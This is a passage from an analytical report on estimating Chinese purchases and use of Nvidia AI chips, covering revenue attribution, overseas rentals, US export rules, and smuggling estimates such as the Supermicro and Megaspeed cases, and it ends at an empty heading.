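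Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to either company. The best evidence of how large those sales are comes from quarters in which Chinese customers received almost no licensed accelerators. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia reported $4.55 billion of China revenue even though no H20s or H200s went to China. Its worldwide revenue outside data centres was $6.37 billion. If Chinese customers accounted for between a quarter and a half of that, $1.4 billion to $3.0 billion of the China revenue remains unexplained.

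The same calculation for the July quarter leaves $3.4 billion to $5.2 billion after subtracting the most that licensed H200s could have contributed. China revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres rose by $0.8 billion, and licensed H200s added less than $0.9 billion. So unless Chinese customers' share of gaming and similar products jumped, at least $1.6 billion of the increase came from other data-centre equipment.

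Sales by Chinese server makers to foreign buyers are a likely reason for the unexplained revenue, but Chinese firms' own networking purchases and foreign data centres could account for some of it. Export rules complicate the server-maker explanation, since a Chinese server maker may need a licence to buy a controlled chip even when its customer is German. It also isn't clear how much of the unexplained revenue came from accelerators.

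Counting the $2.9 billion to $8.6 billion of revenue left unexplained in fiscal 2026 as Chinese firms' own accelerator purchases would badly distort an estimate. At $25,700 per chip, it would add between 113,000 and 334,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022. Without evidence that the chips were for Chinese users, an analyst estimating official sales should leave this revenue out and report it separately.

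Distributors can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on where they and their buyers are based. The table gives the direction of error for estimates of what Chinese firms buy for their own use, wherever they put the chips.

| Intermediary | China line by billing location | By headquarters | By shipping location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firm's invoicing office abroad | Too low | No error | Too low if the goods go to a data centre abroad |
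| Foreign firm's invoicing office in China | Too high | No error | Too high if the goods go to China |
| Taiwanese server maker selling to a Chinese firm | Too low, unless it receives the bill in China | Too low | Too low, unless it takes delivery in China |
| Chinese server maker selling to a foreign buyer | Too high if it receives the bill in China | Too high | Too high if it takes delivery in China |
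| Chinese server maker selling to a Chinese firm | Too low if it receives the bill abroad | No error | Too low if it takes delivery abroad |
| Singaporean distributor selling to a Chinese firm | Too low, unless it receives the bill in China | Too low | Too low, unless the goods go straight to China |
| Hong Kong distributor selling to a foreign buyer | Too high if it receives the bill in Hong Kong | Too high | Too high if it takes delivery in Hong Kong |

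## Counting chips that Chinese firms own or rent outside China

A Chinese firm can use accelerators abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them from a foreign cloud company. If the subsidiary buys directly from Nvidia, the sale counts as China revenue when revenue is assigned by customer headquarters. When revenue is assigned by billing location, the sale counts only if the invoice goes to China. Rented chips don't belong in the China line on either basis, because the cloud company is the buyer, but they can still be counted there if the cloud company bought its servers from a Chinese server maker. Nvidia's regional revenue doesn't measure rented capacity, so analysts have to estimate it from contracts, company filings and press reports.

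### ByteDance in Norway and other cases

The best-documented rental is at Glomfjord in Norway, where the British cloud company Nscale has 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) traces the deal through a $105 million loan agreement for the chips, first signed in June 2025. The agreement names a cloud contract with Spring, a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. A B200 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the cluster equals about 5,760 H100s.

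Because Nscale bought these chips, Nvidia would record the revenue under "Other" if it sold them directly to Nscale, or under the server maker's country if it sold them through a server maker. Nscale's prospectus doesn't name ByteDance either, although Spring provided about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025.

Rental revenue offers a rough check on the number of chips. Epoch AI assumed that a B200 rents for $3 an hour when it tested its estimate for the American cloud company CoreWeave. At that price, 2,304 chips would bring in $60.5 million in a year, so Spring's $24 million would cover just under five months, which is plausible for a contract that started during 2025. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its $140.6 million revenue, or about $73 million. That is enough to rent about 5,600 B200s for those six months at the same price, but it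 is unclear from the filing whether the customer was still ByteDance.

Reports of newer deals are less detailed. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), ByteDance is leasing capacity in Iceland as well as Norway, and Tencent plans to lease capacity in Indonesia in a deal involving about 6,000 GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, as a B200 does, the Tencent deal comes to 15,000 H100-equivalents. "GB300" can also mean a module with two accelerators, which would double the figure.

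To estimate the number of chips from the $3 billion total, an analyst needs to know how long the contracts last. At $3 per chip per hour, $3 billion would rent about 114,000 chips for one year or 23,000 for five years.

ByteDance's largest known project abroad is probably the one in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk calls it the biggest variable in its estimate of remote access and lists it among clusters "built by Chinese entities abroad", so the chips would count as Chinese-owned. Epoch AI, however, describes ByteDance as one of Oracle's cloud customers, which would mean that Oracle probably owns the chips and ByteDance rents them. ChinaTalk also mentions projects by Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, a ByteDance project with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud, and facilities used by the Chinese company INF Tech.

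Chinese firms have rented chips inside the United States too. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres. A search limited to South-East Asia would miss this capacity.

### What US rules allowed

US rules have been stricter on buying chips abroad than on renting them. Since 17 November 2023, a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent has needed a US licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. Before then, a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary could buy H100s without one.

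In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. This left doubt about some older requirements, including the 2023 one. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that applies the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) stresses that the guidance confirmed the 2023 rule and did not create a new one.

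Most H100s that Chinese firms bought lawfully abroad therefore probably date from before mid-November 2023. Purchases during the year when the requirement was in doubt are harder to judge, because some sellers may have believed that it had lapsed. That period overlaps with most of fiscal 2026, so purchases by foreign subsidiaries could be part of the unexplained China revenue for that fiscal year.

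Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese ownership could miss the earlier H100s, because the chips it attributes to Chinese customers are mainly China-specific models. The extra $2.02 billion of China revenue by headquarters in Nvidia's fiscal 2024 figures would have bought about 68,000 H100s at $29,600 each, the middle of Epoch's price range for the H800. The number missed could be lower, since some of the money probably went on other products, or higher, since $2.02 billion is a net figure.

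Renting stayed generally lawful for much longer. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that cloud companies could serve Chinese customers as long as they observed end-use restrictions and checked sanctions lists. Two months later, American lawmakers proposed a bill under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

The rental rules changed on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

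- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the speed measure in US export rules, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
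- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Glomfjord cluster is more than seven times as large. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, Nscale will have to apply for a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. If the US government refuses, Chinese use will fall without any chip moving or any change in Nvidia's past revenue.

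The rule also includes statements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An analyst can avoid that dispute by recording who used the chips and when, and treating legality separately.

Contracts from late 2026 need particular care because some may be for chips that Chinese customers never get to use. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described a rush for foreign capacity a week before the rule took effect. By then, the House of Representatives had already passed a separate bill on remote access.

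### How ChinaTalk estimated remote access

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents comes from a Monte Carlo simulation with these inputs:

- a range of possible computing power for each known cluster that Chinese firms have built abroad, with a narrower range where the number of chips is confirmed, as for INF Tech
- similar ranges for data centres in America, Europe and other parts of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports
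- a multiplier for capacity that nobody has discovered.

Projects in South-East Asia contribute the most. The range runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million, so the top is three times the bottom.

The multiplier has a large effect because it applies to the whole count. If an analyst finds 700,000 H100-equivalents, a multiplier of 1.2 gives 840,000, while a multiplier of 2 gives 1.4 million. Finding another contract improves the initial count but reveals little about how many contracts remain hidden. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

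Documented contracts support only a small part of the total. ChinaTalk's median estimate equals about 178 clusters the size of Glomfjord. Clusters in Malaysia may be far larger, so the estimate could still be right, but it depends mostly on judgements about places where outsiders don't know the number of chips. The estimate dates from no later than April 2026, before the newest Nscale deals and the rental rule.

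ChinaTalk argues that Chinese firms probably can't use this capacity for large-scale training because of delays in sending data over long distances. A reader replied in the comments that the distance to China shouldn't prevent training, and that limits on sending Chinese user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader's argument is stronger for a single large cluster, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building. Distance would matter much more if a firm trained one model across small clusters in several countries. Either way, the chips count towards the computing power that Chinese firms use, since firms can also run models on them.

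### Which chips to include

An analyst can distinguish owned chips from rented ones by asking who paid for them and who keeps them when the contract ends. At Glomfjord, the loan agreement suggests that Nscale owns the chips. If Oracle paid for the chips in Johor, they are rented, even if ByteDance is the only user and the data centre was built to ByteDance's requirements.

The table applies this test to chips outside mainland China, assuming that any Chinese purchase was lawful.

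| Chips abroad | Official sales to Chinese firms | Chips in mainland China | Chips Chinese firms own | Computing power Chinese firms use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese subsidiary buys them for its parent's use | Include | Leave out | Include | Include |
| A Chinese subsidiary buys them and rents them to a foreign firm | Include | Leave out | Include | Leave out |
| A Chinese subsidiary buys them and rents them to another Chinese firm | Include | Leave out | Include once, under the owner | Include once, under the user |
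| A foreign cloud company buys them and rents some to a Chinese firm | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Include the rented part |
| A foreign cloud company has promised them to a Chinese firm but not installed them | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out until service begins |

A figure for rented capacity should also have a date. Rentals can end, so figures from different months can't be added together the way purchases can. If a firm is renting 5,000 chips in January and 8,000 in December, its rented capacity has grown by 3,000, and the total is 8,000 rather than 13,000. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,026,000 shouldn't go into an estimate of one year's purchases either, because it describes the capacity available at one time, including chips that cloud companies bought in earlier years.

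### Counting the same chips twice

Adding rented capacity to a world total of chips sold counts the rented chips twice, since the total already includes them under their owners. If the world has 1 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese firms own 100,000 and rent another 50,000 from foreign companies, adding the rented chips would wrongly raise the world total to 1.05 million.

| Thousand H100-equivalents | By owner | By user | Mixed by mistake |
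| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firms | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 850 | 900 |
| World | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The first two columns are correct. In the last column, the analyst has added the rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from everyone else's. With real figures, adding ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 to Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million would overstate that total by about 5%. Epoch avoids the problem by counting chips by owner and leaving out cloud rentals.

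An estimate for China alone can also count chips twice, because ChinaTalk's figure for remote access covers chips that Chinese firms own as well as chips they rent. If Chinese firms owned 200,000 of the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, and an analyst had already counted those from revenue attributed to China by customer headquarters, the analyst should add only the other 826,000.

"Access" can also include chips that a firm doesn't use. ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably use some of the same capacity, so a chip available to both groups could appear in both countries' totals. Counting only the capacity that customers have reserved avoids this double counting, but cloud companies rarely publish those figures.

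Some chips counted as a foreign cloud's rental capacity may be in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms (McQue 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*), and its missing chips may have been diverted to China. An estimate should count any chip that went to the mainland as diverted and subtract it from the company's rental capacity.

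## Allowing for smuggled chips

A smuggled chip is already in its vendor's accounts. Nvidia sold it to a buyer outside China and recorded the revenue under that buyer's country before the chip was diverted to China. An analyst should add the chip to China's count and subtract it from another country's, leaving the world total unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding them to its world total of roughly 20 million would overstate that total by about 3%.

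When a smuggled chip is added to China's total, the country it is subtracted from depends on who paid Nvidia. If revenue is assigned by customer headquarters, chips bought by Supermicro, a server maker in California, are in the United States line even if the finished servers end up in China. Chips that Nvidia sold directly to the Singapore company Megaspeed are under "Other". A diverted chip is already in the China line if a Chinese server maker bought it for a foreign customer and it later reached China. Some of the $2.9 billion to $8.6 billion of unexplained China revenue in fiscal 2026 could have come from such chips, and an analyst who counted both that revenue and the smuggling estimate would count them twice.

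When adjusting for smuggling, it is safer to move a number of chips from other countries' totals to China's than to move a dollar amount. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, but that figure is what buyers in China paid. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge, so the server makers may have received only $500 million to $670 million. If the other parts of each server added 38% to the cost of its accelerators, as in the earlier H100 example, the accelerators would account for $360 million to $480 million of that. Subtracting the full $1 billion from Nvidia's revenue elsewhere would therefore remove at least twice as much as Nvidia earned from the chips.

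### The alleged cases

Epoch AI starts with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which it takes from indictments and investigative reporting. It leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

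Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the computing power. The other cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

The total also depends on how many of the chips were B200s, the Blackwell model that counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch assumes that B200s made up half of the Supermicro chips and 80% of the Megaspeed chips. If all 130,000 chips had been H100s, the total would be 130,000 H100-equivalents instead of 252,000.

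### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged people associated with Supermicro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but it alleges that "most of the servers" the scheme's intermediary ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The table converts each amount using the average price and mix of models in Epoch's list.

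| Supermicro servers | Value | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly traced to China | $0.51 billion | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| Bottom of Epoch AI's range | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 71,000 |
| Full amount alleged | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

Most of these allegations remain unproven. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a former contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish that $2.5 billion of servers reached China. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a co-founder of Supermicro has pleaded not guilty and two other defendants are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, which blames "three rogue individuals".

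### Megaspeed

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 chips that are unaccounted for.

The missing chips may not all be in China. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)), so some of the 50,000 missing chips could have been in those data centres all along. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

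Later deliveries could also explain part of the gap. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average value of Megaspeed's earlier imports, about $33,800 per chip, that is roughly 23,000 chips. Any that arrived between Nvidia's inspection and the end of November 2025 would be in the import count but not in the catalogue.

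US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in November that the criminal investigation was continuing. Prosecutors had not charged the company as of 8 December 2026. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful".

### A possible overlap

Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because reports said Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. New charges on 8 December 2026 weaken that assumption. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants in the Supermicro case acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The defendants now include a Chinese businessman who, prosecutors say, financed server purchases for Megaspeed and coordinated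 shipments to China.

Some chips may therefore be in both entries. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools, mentions an alleged order of more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that would be at least 8,000 chips, or 14,000 to 18,000 H100-equivalents under Epoch's two chip mixes. But it isn't clear whether the order was delivered or whether Megaspeed's missing chips include these. If all 50,000 missing chips had come from the Supermicro scheme, counting them only once would lower the list's total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

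### From known cases to a total

The list can overstate smuggling because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It can also understate smuggling because investigators and journalists miss cases. Epoch AI corrects for both. Using the middle of each range, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Count 75% of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others. This reduces the list from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100-equivalents.
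2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch's median for the accuracy of the reports, which leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch's median is about 25%, which gives 612,000.

Epoch's simulation draws from the full ranges instead of their middles and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters far more than the other inputs. Epoch's report gives a range of 10% to 80% for this rate in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

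| Share of smuggling detected | Total from the full list, H100-equivalents | Total after steps 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Changing only the detection rate moves the total in the right-hand column from 191,000 to 1.53 million, which covers nearly all of Epoch's range. The possible overlap matters less, because removing Megaspeed from the list would lower the total at a 25% detection rate from 612,000 to 434,000.

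There is little direct evidence for the 25% detection rate. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier deals. That is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than for drug smuggling, but we can't use it to determine whether the rate is 15% or 50%.

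The method can also overstate the total if the analyst keeps the detection rate fixed when a new case comes to light. Suppose an indictment reveals another 20,000 H100-equivalents that reached China in 2025. Multiplying by 80% and dividing by 25% would add 64,000 to the total. But the estimate already included an allowance for undiscovered smuggling, and the new case may be part of it. If so, the detection rate should go up and the total should stay about the same.

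This is a practical problem because enforcement has continued. The Departments of Commerce and Justice had counted 17 defendants across six investigations by mid-November 2026. As more cases from 2024 and 2025 emerge, the 25% figure becomes harder to defend for those years.

### Estimating from the resale market

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. The approach comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

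In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. For most of the period, it assumes each seller handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the H20 needed a licence and the Financial Times found one seller with almost $400 million of sales.

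Multiplying the geometric means of the 2024 ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, gives about 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using this market, so Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through it, which raises the total to 144,000. The simulation can produce much larger totals because a single seller can have 12,000 chips, nearly eight times the geometric mean.

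The reporters spoke to 25 of the 70 distributors and 11 of the 100 shops, so the figures for a typical seller come from a small sample. Sellers may exaggerate, and they may also trade with each other. If one broker sells 500 chips to another, who sells them to an AI company, adding up both brokers' sales counts the chips twice.

The resale estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Adding it to the diversion estimate of 530,000 would count the same chips twice, once when diverted and once when resold.

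### Why the blend is 660,000

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The result is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be below 615,000, because both estimates have a long tail of very large values.

For example, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so that each has a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of draws, and the median of their averages is 650,000, because five of the pairs include a draw of 1 million and therefore average at least 650,000.

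Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, perhaps too much. The blend's lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either estimate. The narrower range would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors, but they rely on some of the same cases and press reports. For example, the Financial Times report on the resale market repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and nobody knows how many of those were part of the scheme in the indictment.

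Epoch writes that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, a slightly stronger claim than its model supports, since about 5% of the model's results fall below 290,000. On Epoch's figures, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the computing power in China even at 290,000, a third at 660,000 and more than half at 1.6 million.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians.

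| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch's numbers are higher because it counts more smuggled chips and assumes they are better. For 2024, it assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% for CNAS, whose count has more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's figures come to 1.44 H100-equivalents per chip, which implies about 30% Blackwells if the rest were H100s. Epoch's higher share is plausible, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

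ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents is the sum of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025, so it counts every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100. Allowing for the A100s, as Epoch does, would lower the total to about 415,000.

ChinaTalk also appears to have calculated its total range by adding the two years' lower bounds (17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500) and upper bounds (780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000). As with errors in revenue and price, combining the extremes makes the range too wide unless the two years' errors move together.

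The three estimates share sources, which makes them agree more closely than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure and Epoch's range for chips per seller both come from CNAS. If sellers actually handled half as many chips, ChinaTalk's 2024 figure and Epoch's resale estimate would both be about twice as high as they should be. Both also rely on the Supermicro indictment, and news of that case raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch's list of cases provides the most independent evidence, but using it requires an assumption about the share of smuggling that goes undetected.

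For purchases in 2025, the relevant figure is Epoch's estimate for that year, 480,000 (with a range of 189,000 to 1,289,000), rather than the cumulative 660,000. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number bought officially. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and it isn't known how well other engineers can repair them.

### Nvidia's changing position

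In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. He had reversed that position by early December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

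*Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares Huang's written statements about Megaspeed, which changed within two days. On 1 December, Huang told House committees that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his Senate statement, he wrote "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which describes only his belief at the time and would remain true even if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

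Nvidia's earlier denials were weak evidence that smuggling was small. NPR reports that Huang told senators Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and a company that can't track its chips after the first sale may have no evidence that they were later diverted. The Senate testimony rules out an estimate of zero smuggled chips, but it gives no count, so it doesn't help an analyst choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

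Nvidia may have better information than outsiders. It catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, and its board has been investigating since 8 November 2026 whether anyone broke export rules, according to Second Order by TKN. A list of the serial numbers missing from those sites, with delivery dates, would show how many of the 50,000 chips arrived after the inspection and how many also appear in the Supermicro case.

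## Dating the purchases when licences, bans and stockpiles intervene

An analyst estimating purchases for a single year also has to assign each purchase to the right year. This correction is usually small, but it mattered much more in 2025 and 2026, when Nvidia's sales to China started and stopped as the American and Chinese governments changed their rules. In those years, figures for orders, unsold stock and stored chips were often several times larger than actual sales.

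### When a sale becomes revenue

Under US accounting rules, a vendor records hardware revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, usually on shipment or delivery, depending on the contract. Orders and deposits don't count as revenue.

Nvidia's customer is often a server maker, so one purchase can have several dates. The table follows an invented order for 8,000 H20s.

| Event | Date | Where an analyst might see it |
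| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese firm orders 1,000 servers | 2 December 2024 | Press reports about orders |
| Nvidia delivers the chips to the server maker | 20 January 2025 | Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2025 |
| The server maker delivers the servers | 10 March 2025 | The Chinese firm's capital spending |
| The firm starts using them | 12 May 2025 | Estimates of computing power in use |

Order dates and delivery dates suit different questions, but an analyst shouldn't mix them. Using press reports of orders to estimate 2024 purchases and deliveries to estimate 2025 purchases would count twice any chips ordered in 2024 and delivered in 2025.

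A chip's location doesn't always show whether the vendor has sold it. In a "bill-and-hold" sale, the customer buys goods but asks the vendor to store them, and the vendor can record the revenue before delivery if the sale meets strict conditions. Under consignment, a distributor holds goods that the vendor still owns, so the vendor records no revenue until the distributor sells them.

Payment can come later still. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion on 26 July 2026, equal to about 60 days of that quarter's revenue.

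Orders are the least reliable of these measures. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a later Reuters report, gives their combined sticker price as more than $35 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. If Nvidia classes the cards as workstation products, the order is worth more than four times that amount, so most of the cards had probably not been delivered.

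The delay between Nvidia's sale and the finished server has a limited effect on annual totals, because chips that slip into the next year are partly offset by chips arriving from the year before. Suppose Nvidia sells 400,000 chips for China in one year and 600,000 in the next, at a steady rate within each year, and servers take eight weeks to build. About 92,000 of the second year's chips arrive in the third year, but 62,000 from the first year arrive in the second, so the second year's total falls by only about 31,000. The correction would be much larger if sales surged or stopped near the end of a year.

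### From fiscal quarters to calendar quarters

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Its fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 (*Form 10-K*, 2026), so most of it fell in calendar 2025.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Dates | Closest calendar quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 27 January to 27 April 2025 | January to March 2025 |
| Second | 28 April to 27 July 2025 | April to June 2025 |
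| Third | 28 July to 26 October 2025 | July to September 2025 |
| Fourth | 27 October 2025 to 25 January 2026 | October to December 2025 |

Each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters ends almost four weeks after the closest calendar quarter, so matching quarters by the month in which they end assigns revenue to the wrong calendar quarter. For example, opencapital.sh labels Nvidia's quarter to 26 July 2026 as the third calendar quarter, although 65 of its 91 days fell before July.

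To convert Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sales to calendar 2025, analysts add sales from 1 to 26 January 2025 and subtract sales from 1 to 25 January 2026. Nvidia doesn't publish figures for part of a quarter, so analysts usually assume that sales were even throughout each quarter. The H20 row below uses the earlier estimate of $13.3 billion for fiscal 2025, or about $3.3 billion a quarter.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2026 | Add January 2025 | Subtract January 2026 | Calendar 2025 |
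| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China revenue by headquarters | 19.68 | 2.23 | 0.84 | 21.07 |
| H20 sales to China | 4.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 5.61 |

Switching from fiscal 2026 to calendar 2025 changes total China revenue by only 7% but raises H20 sales by 20%. At about $11,400 a chip, using the fiscal year in place of the calendar year would miss about 83,000 H20s.

Spreading sales evenly works badly when a rule changes in the middle of a quarter. The US government began to require a licence for the H20 on 9 April 2025, after 72 of the quarter's 91 days. Spreading the quarter's $4.6 billion of H20 sales over all 91 days would put $1.4 billion of them after 31 March, compared with only $0.5 billion if they were spread over the 72 days before the rule. The difference is about 75,000 chips, which matters for a quarterly series but not for an annual total, because the whole quarter was in 2025.

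### The H20 before and after the April 2025 rule

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, before the licence requirement took effect. At that rate, sales for the full quarter would have been $5.8 billion, about 75% more than the average quarter in fiscal 2025. If Nvidia had also been able to ship the $2.5 billion of H20s it had to hold back, sales for the quarter would have been $7.1 billion.

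Chinese firms may have been stockpiling because they expected new restrictions. But Nvidia said the rule would cost it about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. If customers had only been buying early, Nvidia would have expected sales to fall that quarter, so demand was probably growing as well. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Nvidia opposed the controls and had a reason to overstate the loss.

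When firms stockpile chips, a clear purchase date does not establish when they started using them. A firm that bought H20s in March 2025 could have installed them over the rest of the year. Its computing power would then have kept growing during the July quarter, when Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers.

Counting the $2.5 billion of unshipped chips as later deliveries would also be a mistake. It would add about 219,000 H20s, at $11,400 each, to the estimate of Chinese purchases. Nvidia's H20 sales in the July quarter went to a customer outside China, and sales under the licences granted in August came to only about $60 million, enough for about 5,300 chips.

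### What the $4.5 billion charge measured

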